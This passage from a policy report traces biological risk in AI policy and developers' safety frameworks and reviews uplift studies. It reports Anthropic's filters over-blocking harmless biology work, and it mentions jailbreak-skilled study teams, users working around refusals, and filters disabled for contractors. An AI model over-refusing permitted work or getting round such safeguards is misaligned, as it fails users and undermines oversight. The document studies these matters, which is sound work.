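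SB 53 also excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion brings something like the idea of uplift into law. It is hard to apply to a model that gathers scattered facts and corrects a beginner's mistakes, because the coaching might be new even if every fact is public.

### Washington after the order

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the reporting requirement and the separate threshold for biological models.

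Biology remained part of American policy after the revocation. The AI Action Plan of July 2025, which mainly aimed to speed up AI development, included a section headed "Invest in Biosecurity". It called for institutions with federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from sellers that check orders and customers, and for enforcement in place of voluntary promises. It also asked sellers to share data so that a customer could not split a dangerous order among several sellers. Hopkins notes that her centre had recommended several of these provisions, which is direct evidence that biosecurity specialists influenced the text under a second president.

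The plan's passage on testing listed the risks of cyberattacks first, then those of CBRN weapons and explosives. It assigned the testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Biden administration had set up within NIST as an AI safety institute and which was later renamed. CAISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes CAISI's focus as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

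By the end of Biden's term, the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security, according to former officials quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, from August 2026. The team shrank after Trump returned, and at times nobody there worked exclusively on biosecurity. The administration emptied the White House pandemic office, which it revived only when Ebola spread in Africa in 2026, and closed a health security unit in the National Security Council. A White House official responded that its commitment to addressing AI and biological risks was "clear and ongoing". The written policy partly supports this claim, but carrying it out requires staff, and the government missed its own August 2025 deadline for new DNA rules by fifteen months.

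### The cyber order of June 2026

The Trump administration's first order on dangerous frontier models left out biology. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), signed on 2 June, directs agencies to develop a secret test of models' cyber capabilities. The head of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A model that could guide a beginner through making a pathogen would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and the order expressly rules out a mandatory licence.

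The newsletter mattsbiodefense, in *Five Things* (2026), called the omission of biology conspicuous. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), the order was an attempt to strengthen defences as models such as Claude Mythos revealed alarming software flaws. The fairly simple explanation for the omission is that officials could see these flaws, whereas the evidence on biology still consisted of test scores, trials and forecasts. The shortage of biosecurity staff may also have mattered, because it left few people in the White House to argue for a wider order.

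The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. No government text had gone that far on biological risks.

Biology returned in September, when Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: monitoring of models inside the company, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members. Biosecurity is listed second, after cybersecurity and before chemical threats, among the risks the monitoring should cover. The accord creates no legal duties, though *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns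 day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

| Text | Dangers named, in order |
|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyber; tool use; self-replication; societal risks |
| Executive Order 14110, interim reports, October 2023 | Biological weapons; cyber; tool use; self-replication |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Cybersecurity; biotechnology; disinformation |
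| Seoul company pledge, May 2024 | No particular weapon or field |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | CBRN; loss of control; cyber; manipulation |
| AI Action Plan, passage on testing, July 2025 | Cyber; CBRN and explosives |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | CBRN; unsupervised cyberattack or crime; loss of control |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Cyber only |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Cybersecurity; biosecurity; chemical threats |

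American federal texts listed biology first in 2023 and cyber first from 2025, and the later order is not alphabetical. Texts in Europe and California kept weapons first, but grouped biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones (CBRN) rather than listing biology alone.

Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, objected that the accord let companies decide when a risk had become serious enough to act on. In *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026), he contrasts this with his team's response to a bird flu alert from Cambodia in 2023. The team had agreed beforehand to treat sustained spread between people as the sign of an emergency. It found no such spread, and he advised against alerting the president. He wants similar triggers for AI, each with a planned response. One would be evidence that a person without advanced expertise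 had used AI to overcome laboratory problems that normally require an expert's judgement. The 2023 commitments had the same weakness as the accord, since they specified what companies should test for but not which result should stop a release.

### DNA screening outlasts the order

The most durable part of Biden's order puts most of its requirements on companies that sell DNA and on their customers. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a letter asking Congress to make every seller of synthetic DNA and RNA check its orders and customers. They warned that the knowledge barriers protecting people from biological weapons might "meaningfully erode". Three years earlier, the companies' only recorded request to the White House was about cybersecurity.

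The letter was convenient for them because the law they wanted would regulate other businesses. It was also sensible, because a would-be attacker can try several chatbots, including open models without working safeguards, but still needs physical material. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the policy's momentum to support from both parties and industry, and to biosecurity incidents.

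On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the 2024 screening framework. Under the new policy, people and institutions with federal money for biological research must buy DNA and RNA from certified suppliers, which have to check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up both molecules. The policy also covers benchtop machines that make DNA. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

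The screening requirement does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out. A terrorist would probably be among these private buyers. Many suppliers may screen all their customers anyway, but one that serves only private buyers has little reason to pay for screening. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend mandatory screening beyond federally funded buyers, but neither had passed by mid-November.

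## Biology as a threshold in the developers' safety frameworks

The July 2023 pledge did not specify which test results would oblige a company to act. Anthropic published its own rules on this in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three included biological weapons, but the first two had more detailed tests for other dangers. Biology clearly became the leading concern later, partly because Anthropic and OpenAI removed or downgraded those other dangers.

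### How a threshold works

A capability threshold specifies an ability, a test for it, and a response that the developer promises in advance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) is the easiest to work through because it includes sample tests. In one, undergraduates with some biology coursework try to write instructions for producing a dangerous agent. Some have only a search engine, while others also have the model. OpenAI left the results blank, so the numbers that follow are invented.

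Suppose 12 of the 100 students in one group succeed with the search engine alone, and 15 of the 100 in the other succeed with the model. Chance could easily produce a gap of up to about ten between groups of this size, so OpenAI would rate the model "low", meaning about as useful as a textbook or a search engine, and could release it without extra biological safeguards.

A year later, OpenAI repeats the test with a stronger model, and 40 students succeed with the model while 12 succeed without it. Chance can no longer plausibly explain the difference. OpenAI must now decide whether the model meets the "high" threshold. A model meets the part of that threshold concerning beginners if it helps anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, to create a threat.

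OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no passing score for biological risk, and good written instructions don't prove that someone could build a weapon, so people have to judge whether a model has reached the threshold. The company's Preparedness team presents the evidence to an internal advisory group, which makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders. The board can overrule the leaders' decision.

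If the leaders accept the "high" rating, OpenAI has to tighten security against theft and cannot release the model until safeguards bring the risk down to "medium". Staff add the safeguards and run the test again. If only 14 students now succeed with the model, OpenAI can release it, but if 35 still succeed, the company has to improve the safeguards or limit the model to trusted users. OpenAI cannot further develop a model rated "critical" even with its safeguards, except to make it safer.

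### Anthropic borrows the laboratory's levels

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 19 September, Anthropic (2023) defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. It gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. It left misinformation and bias to other policies.

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use. Level 1 laboratories work with microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, while level 4 laboratories handle the deadliest, such as Ebola, in sealed suits or cabinets. Anthropic placed a chess program at ASL-1 and Claude 2, then its best model, at ASL-2. ASL-3 covered dangers that near-future models might pose, and Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model.

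The analogy with biosafety levels was useful because it tied stricter precautions to greater danger, but it was a weaker guide to what those precautions should be. A laboratory usually knows which virus it is handling, whereas Anthropic was writing rules for systems that nobody had built, which it compared to "building the airplane while flying it". A model's abilities can also grow after training if someone gives it tools or trains it a little more. Anthropic therefore counted among a model's abilities any that a developer could bring out for less than 1 percent of the original training cost.

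Anthropic named its AI Safety Levels after biosafety levels, which are about containing dangerous things. It applied its levels to models that might copy themselves as well as to models that might help people make weapons, so the name is not evidence that Anthropic feared biology most.

A model reached ASL-3 if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help, or if access to it would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm". Anthropic measured the increase against search engines and textbooks, and excluded other companies' language models from the comparison so that developers could not use one another's models as an excuse. The misuse criterion did not mention biology, and the policy applied it to both CBRN and cyber threats.

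Anthropic called bioweapons its "first area of effort" and was already developing tests with outside biosecurity experts. It planned to work with specialists in cyberattacks and the other weapons "in the near future". When Anthropic announced the policy, its only example of deliberate misuse was terrorists or governments using a model to create bioweapons.

The published tests for autonomy were nevertheless much more detailed. Anthropic described five tasks, including adding a feature to a web program and secretly altering another language model's behaviour. A model had ten tries at each task, with a budget of about $1,000 a try, and would set off the alarm if it completed at least half of them. For biology, Anthropic published no tasks or pass mark, only a plan to work out who might attack and how, which abilities would help them, and how to test for those abilities.

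Secrecy explains part of the difference, since publishing a biology test could be dangerous. But Anthropic also acknowledged "fundamental uncertainties and disagreements about every layer" of the misuse work. For autonomy, it had help from ARC Evals (now METR), which specialised in testing whether models could copy themselves.

Anthropic immediately applied the policy to Claude 2, placing it at ASL-2 based on that year's expert testing. That level required refusals, a usage policy and an automatic filter for harmful requests. Anthropic thought the next generation of models might reach ASL-3.

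At that level, Anthropic would have to protect the model against theft by criminals and terrorists. The model, with its safeguards on, would also have to withhold seriously dangerous help from world-class experts who spent dozens of hours on each subject trying to get it. The subjects had to include cybersecurity and CBRN weapons. Anthropic promised to pause training if its security was not ready in time.

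Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more chips, so that no model would pass a threshold unnoticed. It aimed to have the tests trigger a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If a model became dangerous at 600 units, the tests would trigger the warning at 100. A model at 99 units would not trigger it, but the next test would come at 396, still below 600.

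This arithmetic works only if the alarm is in fact set at a sixth, which requires knowing how abilities grow with compute. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy updates page that its first-year tests in one unnamed domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the margin. The company dropped the figure in October 2024.

### OpenAI's four categories

OpenAI's framework of 18 December 2023 tracked cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy, in that order. OpenAI had given the British AI summit a list in the same order, with self-replication in place of model autonomy. But Aleksander Madry, who led the Preparedness team, put persuasion first and CBRN third in a statement for a Senate forum shortly before the framework appeared.

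Each category had four levels. For CBRN weapons they were:

| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Provide information about as useful as textbooks and search engines |
| Medium | Help people who are already experts to create a known threat |
| High | Help people with basic training to create a threat, or help an expert develop a new one |
| Critical | Help anyone create a known threat, help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or carry out the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human |

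OpenAI gave three sample tests for CBRN threats, four for cybersecurity, five for autonomy and nine for persuasion. The persuasion tests covered political articles, long conversations with a digital "friend", donations to charity and phishing. OpenAI also wrote two scenarios to show how its procedures would work, neither of which involved a weapon. One concerned a model with "high" persuasive ability and the other a forecast of "critical" cyber ability.

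The framework emphasizes biology in only one place, where OpenAI explains that help for people with basic training calls for drastic action, "especially for biological and chemical risks", because the materials are easier to obtain than those for nuclear weapons. A reader who didn't know about the briefings in Washington could reasonably have concluded that persuasion worried OpenAI more than biology did.

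### Google DeepMind, Meta and the later adopters

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 set two "critical capability levels" each for biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, and one for autonomy. A model would reach one of the biosecurity levels by "significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats" and the other by enabling an expert to develop new ones. The framework gave biology its own category but left out chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons.

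DeepMind described several grades of security and of limits on release, and planned to choose among them when a model approached a level rather than fix a response to each level in advance. In February 2025 it replaced the two biological levels with a single level for CBRN weapons, which covered helping people with few resources cause mass casualties. In September 2025 it added a level for harmful manipulation, broadening its list while OpenAI and Anthropic were narrowing theirs.

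Meta's first framework, from February 2025, covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and was already built around outcomes to prevent. Meta would not release a model that greatly increased the chance of such an outcome, and would stop developing one that uniquely enabled it. Withholding a model mattered more for Meta than for its competitors because Meta had published its models' weights, and safeguards do little once weights are public.

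Most of the later frameworks followed the pledge that companies made in Seoul in 2024. Amazon's threshold is "expert-level, interactive instruction" that would let a non-specialist reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon. Even the framework from Magic, a start-up that builds coding assistants, covered help with biological weapons.

xAI chose a different kind of rule in August 2025. It would release a model only if the model answered fewer than one in twenty of the restricted questions put to it. This measures how well the safeguards work and not what the model knows, so a model with expert knowledge of weapons could pass by refusing reliably. The rule is easier to check than most, but it gives little protection if someone steals the model.

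### Anthropic narrows its list

In October 2024 Anthropic rewrote its policy to give each dangerous ability its own threshold. It replaced the general threshold for misuse with one for CBRN weapons, which a model would reach if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic left cyberattacks, which the 2023 threshold had included, for further investigation.

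Anthropic also downgraded its threshold for self-replication, the danger for which it had published its most detailed tests, to a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing. It had decided that the abilities it first had in mind did not need ASL-3 safeguards. It added thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. CBRN weapons were now the only kind of misuse with its own threshold, even though Anthropic mentioned no new finding about biology in its changelog.

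Anthropic made two smaller changes in 2025. In March it added a CBRN threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme. On 14 May it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill to steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

The timing makes it look as though Anthropic weakened a requirement that it could not meet. Anthropic argued that the danger from beginners with biological weapons comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the model's refusals on every subject than through theft. That is plausible for beginners, but an insider who stole the model could still pass it to a more capable group. The argument would also have been more convincing if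 Anthropic had made it in the original policy.

Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in the third version, dated February 2026. It separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and no longer promised to meet the industry standard alone. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. It also stopped defining future AI Safety Levels because it had found fixed lists of controls too rigid, so the laboratory analogy now survives mainly in the name of its current protections.

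Anthropic's weapons thresholds now covered only chemical and biological weapons, and it made its firmest commitments on these. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic promised to keep at least its ASL-3 protections against these weapons whatever its competitors did. For AI systems that might commit sabotage, it promised to describe their abilities and its monitoring, and for automated research, to pursue a list of goals.

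In the July 2026 version of Anthropic's framework, the threshold for known weapons still describes people with basic technical backgrounds. Anthropic revised the threshold for new weapons in May 2026, and it now depends on whether a model can replace "the scarce human expertise" needed to develop them. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhD graduates that would otherwise need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. It judges the model's effect against a world in which only the best AI of 2023 is available.

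This is much closer to Matheny's fear of new pathogens than to the early worry about beginners. It is also harder to test, because a randomised trial can hardly recruit a large sample of world-leading weapons specialists, as it can with undergraduates. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the new wording among the main changes to the policy.

Two reports from the same month described how the safeguards worked in practice. *'Access versus catastrophe'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut the number of biology questions blocked on Claude Fable 5 by about 85 percent, because the filters were stopping too much harmless work. They still blocked dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) described a lapse, disclosed by Anthropic itself, in which the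 filters were off for contractors for 11 months. The lapse involved contractors and not the public, which limits the danger. But Anthropic had promised in its 2023 policy that automatic detection would cover internal use too, and no one outside the company could have noticed that the filters were off.

### OpenAI drops persuasion

OpenAI published the second version of its framework on 15 April 2025. The new version tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Nuclear and radiological weapons became research subjects, along with most of the old autonomy category, and OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework.

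Biology was now first on the list. OpenAI put it ahead of chemistry because biological threats are potentially more severe, and said it would prioritise biological tests and use their results to rate the whole category. A model could therefore reach the "high" level for chemical weapons because of its results on biological tests. For nuclear weapons, OpenAI mentioned the difficulty of handling classified information, which suggests that practical obstacles to testing also affected the list.

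OpenAI also changed the biological thresholds. It dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, and "high" now meant meaningful help for novices to create known threats. "Critical" meant helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carrying out the whole process without a human. A model that helped an expert develop a new but fairly weak threat would have been "high" in 2023 but was now below both levels. OpenAI had originally included such threats because it saw them as an early sign of worse ones.

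OpenAI requires more safeguards for a "high" rating in cybersecurity than for one in biology. Both require security against theft and protection against misuse, but cybersecurity also requires safeguards against the model itself acting against OpenAI's wishes, since a model skilled at hacking might get around the company's own controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the new version, notes that the new framework contains no details of the tests. The 2023 framework had at least sketched some.

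OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, through limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse. It said persuasion did not fit its new criteria for tracked risks and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

That month, critics told *Fortune* that this was a mistake. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, pointed to the growing persuasive power of language models and wondered whether OpenAI cared mainly about revenue. Courtney Radsch, who studies technology policy, objected that persuasion can be extremely dangerous for groups such as children and people living under authoritarian governments.

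Radsch's objection does not quite answer OpenAI, which had not denied that persuasion does harm. The framework covers harm that is severe (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) and either immediate or irreparable. Propaganda fits these criteria badly because it usually works slowly and people can sometimes undo its effects.

One weakness in OpenAI's explanation is that the company adopted the criteria in the same document that removed persuasion. Sixteen months earlier, it had written that a model at the "critical" level of persuasion would be "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". It did not explain why it had changed its mind. A lack of tests is unlikely to be the whole reason, because OpenAI had already been rating models on persuasion. In August 2024, it rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion, just over the threshold, and "low"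 in every other category.

Manipulation returned to OpenAI's frameworks through regulation. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how it complies with Californian and European rules and covers all four risks in the European code of practice, including harmful manipulation. At publication, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. OpenAI therefore assesses manipulation for regulators, but manipulation is not one of the categories that can stop a release under the Preparedness Framework.

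### Did the developers copy one another?

The frameworks share an origin. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts its writer's work with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies and pitch it to others. Anthropic thanked METR, under its old name, for "substantial advice". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written in response to the British government, Anthropic said it hoped all frontier developers would adopt similar policies.

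OpenAI acknowledged the existing scaling policies in its first framework, and DeepMind wrote that the wider discussion of them had informed its own framework. The three developers' frameworks are also similar in technical details. All three tied testing to growth in effective compute. OpenAI planned to test after every twofold increase, Anthropic after every fourfold increase and DeepMind after every sixfold increase. Anthropic and DeepMind also planned to test every three months to catch improvements made after training.

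Developers continued to borrow from each other's frameworks in 2025. OpenAI wrote in a footnote that Meta's framework had partly informed its own five criteria. Meta had used four of them, with "catastrophic" where OpenAI wrote "severe", and OpenAI added the fifth, "measurable". In another footnote, OpenAI wrote that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's.

None of this shows that the companies copied the biological threshold itself. Its most distinctive feature is the unskilled person whom the model helps, and that person is missing from Anthropic's 2023 threshold:

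| Date | Text | Whom the model helps |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | No one in particular; "lower barriers to entry" |
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Attackers other than states, at first; no level of skill given |
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Non-experts |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Anyone with basic training in a relevant field |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | A non-expert |
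| October 2024 | Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds |
| February 2025 | Meta | People with low or moderate skill |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background |

Anthropic published the first framework but added this feature more than a year later, after the White House, OpenAI and DeepMind had used it. The GPT-4 system card, which predates all of these texts, already contained the idea. The later developers therefore did not simply copy Anthropic. The companies and the government probably drew on the same tests and advisers, then borrowed phrases from one another.

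Some evidence suggests that each company reached its own conclusion. DeepMind wrote that it chose its four fields after initial research into where future models were most likely to be dangerous. The companies' lists also differed, so they did not copy them whole from one another. OpenAI tracked persuasion when Anthropic did not, DeepMind added manipulation after OpenAI had dropped persuasion, and Meta left out autonomy.

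The developers' agreement on biology therefore needs an explanation specific to biology, and they may simply share a view of the danger. However, the White House commitments and Gryphon's work for several developers had already given many of them the same starting point, so the biological thresholds at nine companies were not all set through independent assessments of the risk.

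## What the early studies showed about AI help with biological weapons

Anthropic and OpenAI based their first misuse thresholds on uplift, but in 2023 neither company could cite a finished study that had measured it. RAND published the first one in January 2024, and OpenAI published another at the end of that month. By then biology was already in the White House commitments, an executive order and both companies' frameworks, so measurements of uplift cannot have been the reason it was included. Neither study found a statistically significant effect, but OpenAI still moved biology to the top of its list the following year.

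### Why uplift needs a comparison group

A laboratory trial from 2025 shows how misleading a test without a comparison group could be. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave some beginners access to the best AI models of the time, while others had only search engines, videos and ordinary websites. In the group with AI, 69 percent learned to grow human cells in the laboratory, a skill that people traditionally learn from a mentor, compared with 55 percent in the group without it. Without the second group, the 69 percent would have looked like strong evidence of what chatbots can teach. The best estimate of what the models added is about 14 percentage points, and some of that difference may be due to chance.

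Researchers assign people to the groups at random, then calculate the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one they saw. This probability is the p-value, and by convention a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. A result that isn't significant does not show that the model made no difference, because the study may have had too little statistical power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real.

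Red teaming has no comparison group. Gryphon's specialists could show that Claude answered hard questions, but they knew which questions to ask and which answers to believe, and they did not have to act on the advice. An uplift study needs participants who are more like the attacker.

### Twelve teams at RAND

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise in which researchers played terrorists. Twelve three-person teams each wrote a plan for a biological attack in one of four fictional scenarios. The attackers in these scenarios included a doomsday cult and a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had a language model from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. The exercise did not include laboratory work.

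Four biologists and four security specialists then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND multiplied each plan's biological and operational scores and took the square root, which penalises lopsided plans. This makes sense because good logistics are of little use to an attacker whose biology doesn't work. One team, for example, scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, which gives 2.37 by RAND's method, compared with an ordinary average of about 2.9.

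Plans written with only the internet averaged 3.52, and plans written with a model averaged 3.30. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64 percent of the time. None of the plans was good enough to be the basis for an effective attack.

The study had only twelve teams, and the scores RAND published imply a margin of error of about one point in either direction. The true effect could plausibly have been anything from a loss of 1.25 points to a gain of 0.8. The study would have had a four-in-five chance of detecting a benefit only if the models had added about 1.4 points, enough to lift a typical plan from "significant flaws" to "several modest flaws". It is decent evidence against a dramatic effect, but it was too small to show whether there was a modest one.

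The make-up of a team mattered more than its access to a model. RAND added three teams to one of the scenarios and gave each of them a model. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or AI, and their plans came last and third from last among the fifteen. RAND ran no similar team without a model, so it's unclear whether the models helped them. The third team, which was skilled at getting past a model's safeguards, wrote the highest-scoring plan. RAND attributed this to careful reading of the scientific literature. That plan also didn't go through the formal review that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

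One of the two models refused so many questions that its users went back to Google. A member of one team said it "just saves time". RAND therefore measured what people could get from a model with its safeguards on, which may be much less than the model could have provided without them.

A month before RAND published its study, Casagrande, whose company had collaborated on it, gave a Senate forum a more worrying account. He wrote that teams with a model had planned the operational side of an attack significantly better, but had done no differently on the scientific side. He called the finding preliminary because there were so few teams. In the final report, the overall effect was not significant, and biological scores were on average 0.75 points lower with a model. The results for one of the two models were similar to what he had described, with its users scoring higher than the internet-only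 team on operations in three scenarios and tying in the fourth, but the other model's results showed no such pattern.

RAND then overstated the result in the opposite direction. It concluded that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor (quoted in Walsh 2024, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). The results from the twelve teams supported only the weaker claim that the study found no increase.

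### OpenAI's hundred participants

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial with a simpler design. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could use both the internet and GPT-4. Each person worked alone on five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Gryphon wrote the tasks and marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

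Casagrande co-authored the trial, and his consultancy had now worked on Anthropic's red teaming, RAND's exercise and OpenAI's trial. One firm's view of which knowledge matters therefore shaped all three. This doesn't make the results suspect, because the markers didn't know which participants had used the model.

| Average gain with GPT-4, on a 10-point scale | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
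| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant. OpenAI used a stricter threshold than usual because it had tested several measures on several tasks, and twenty tests at the usual threshold would produce about one false positive on average even if the model had no effect. It acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only measure, with no correction needed. The correction is meant to prevent researchers from picking the most favourable measure afterwards, but most people would have chosen total accuracy in advance. The trial is best read as weak evidence of a small benefit, which is close to OpenAI's own phrase, "at most a mild uplift".

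With 25 people in each group, a test using the usual threshold for statistical significance has a four-in-five chance of detecting a benefit only if the average person with the model outscores about three quarters of the people without it. The trial's stricter threshold meant that the benefit had to be even larger to have the same chance of being detected. OpenAI said that the trial could detect only very large effects.

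The results don't establish that GPT-4 helps experts more than beginners, because the experts used a special version that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the public version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. They were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended.

GPT-4 saved no time in the trial, although its system card had reported in 2023 that it could save several hours of research. This may be because the tasks took only 20 to 30 minutes each. OpenAI was also surprised by how much dangerous material was already online, including step-by-step instructions and advice on fixing problems. By contrast, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had told the Senate six months earlier that some of the necessary knowledge could not be found on Google or in textbooks. OpenAI concluded that a lack of laboratory access and expertise was more likely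 to hold people back than a lack of information.

OpenAI nevertheless argued against taking much comfort from the lack of statistical significance. Scientists set significance thresholds to avoid reporting effects that don't exist, but for a dangerous capability, missing a real effect may be much worse than raising a false alarm. That is a good reason to run larger trials and to act on weaker evidence, though the evidence is still weak.

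### Missing evidence and missing skill

One of the two best-known criticisms of the time was about the evidence. In a November 2023 post, the anonymous blogger 1a3orn went through the citations on biological risk in a policy paper that argued for restricting the open release of powerful models. The best were Anthropic's public statements, which rested on data that no outsider could see. Most of the others led back to a single experiment with no control group, the one-hour exercise in an MIT classroom. The long list of references gave the impression of many independent findings when there were hardly any.

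In the report on its trial, OpenAI cites the GPT-4 system card, Anthropic's statements, the MIT exercise and three other works as showing that models can share information about biological threats. It names RAND's exercise as the only study to have compared a model with existing resources. The policy papers, testimony and safety frameworks of 2023 were all produced without such a comparison. Readers had no way to know whether the confidential findings were sound. They might have been, so 1a3orn's check does not show that the danger was imaginary.

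Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disputed the premise that information is the main obstacle to building biological weapons. She argued that attackers lack tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from hands-on practice. If she is right, a model could score perfectly on every written test and still be of little use to a beginner.

The developers answered both criticisms mainly by saying that they had been talking about future models. Amodei had forecast a danger two to three years away, so studies of 2023 models could not refute his forecast. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful to an attacker.

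This reply is fair, but it means accepting that the ranking rested on a forecast rather than a demonstrated danger. Because the forecast had a date, later trials could test it.

Anthropic also had a direct answer to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. Unlike a website, a model can respond to the particular problem when a procedure goes wrong and suggest what to try next, so it might pass on some of the unwritten advice that used to require a colleague. Planning exercises like RAND's and OpenAI's could not test whether it does so well enough for a beginner.

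### Better scores and better plans

Models soon outscored virologists on written tests of laboratory problem-solving, such as the Virology Capabilities Test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. METR reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model was beating most experts even in their own specialties.

A model can beat the experts and still be wrong often, because the experts' average score was only 22 percent. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic tested in 2026, scored 57 percent, so it got more than four in ten questions wrong. A beginner would probably miss many of the mistakes that an experienced virologist might notice.

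Planning trials also began to show a difference between people with and without AI. In 2025 Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. People with Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than those with only the internet and made substantially fewer critical mistakes.

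Anthropic contrasted this with RAND's result and took it as a sign of how much models had improved since 2023. Better models probably explain most of the difference. But RAND's teams had struggled with refusals and Anthropic's participants had not, so removing the safeguards may explain some of it. RAND's teams also had far longer to work, which gave the internet-only teams more chance to find what they needed.

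The data company Scale AI and SecureBio tested beginners on a wider set of written and programming tasks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). One group of 10 people came from fields such as English and philosophy and answered questions over two months. Another group of 47 had technical backgrounds and programming experience, and most of them did one long task each. Beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

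A critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that the multiplier describes a rise from about 5 percent correct to 17 percent. The gain is large by the standards of earlier studies, but someone who is wrong five times out of six is not close to carrying out a difficult project. The models working alone often did better than the beginners using them, which suggests that the beginners did not ask for the best answers or did not recognise them.

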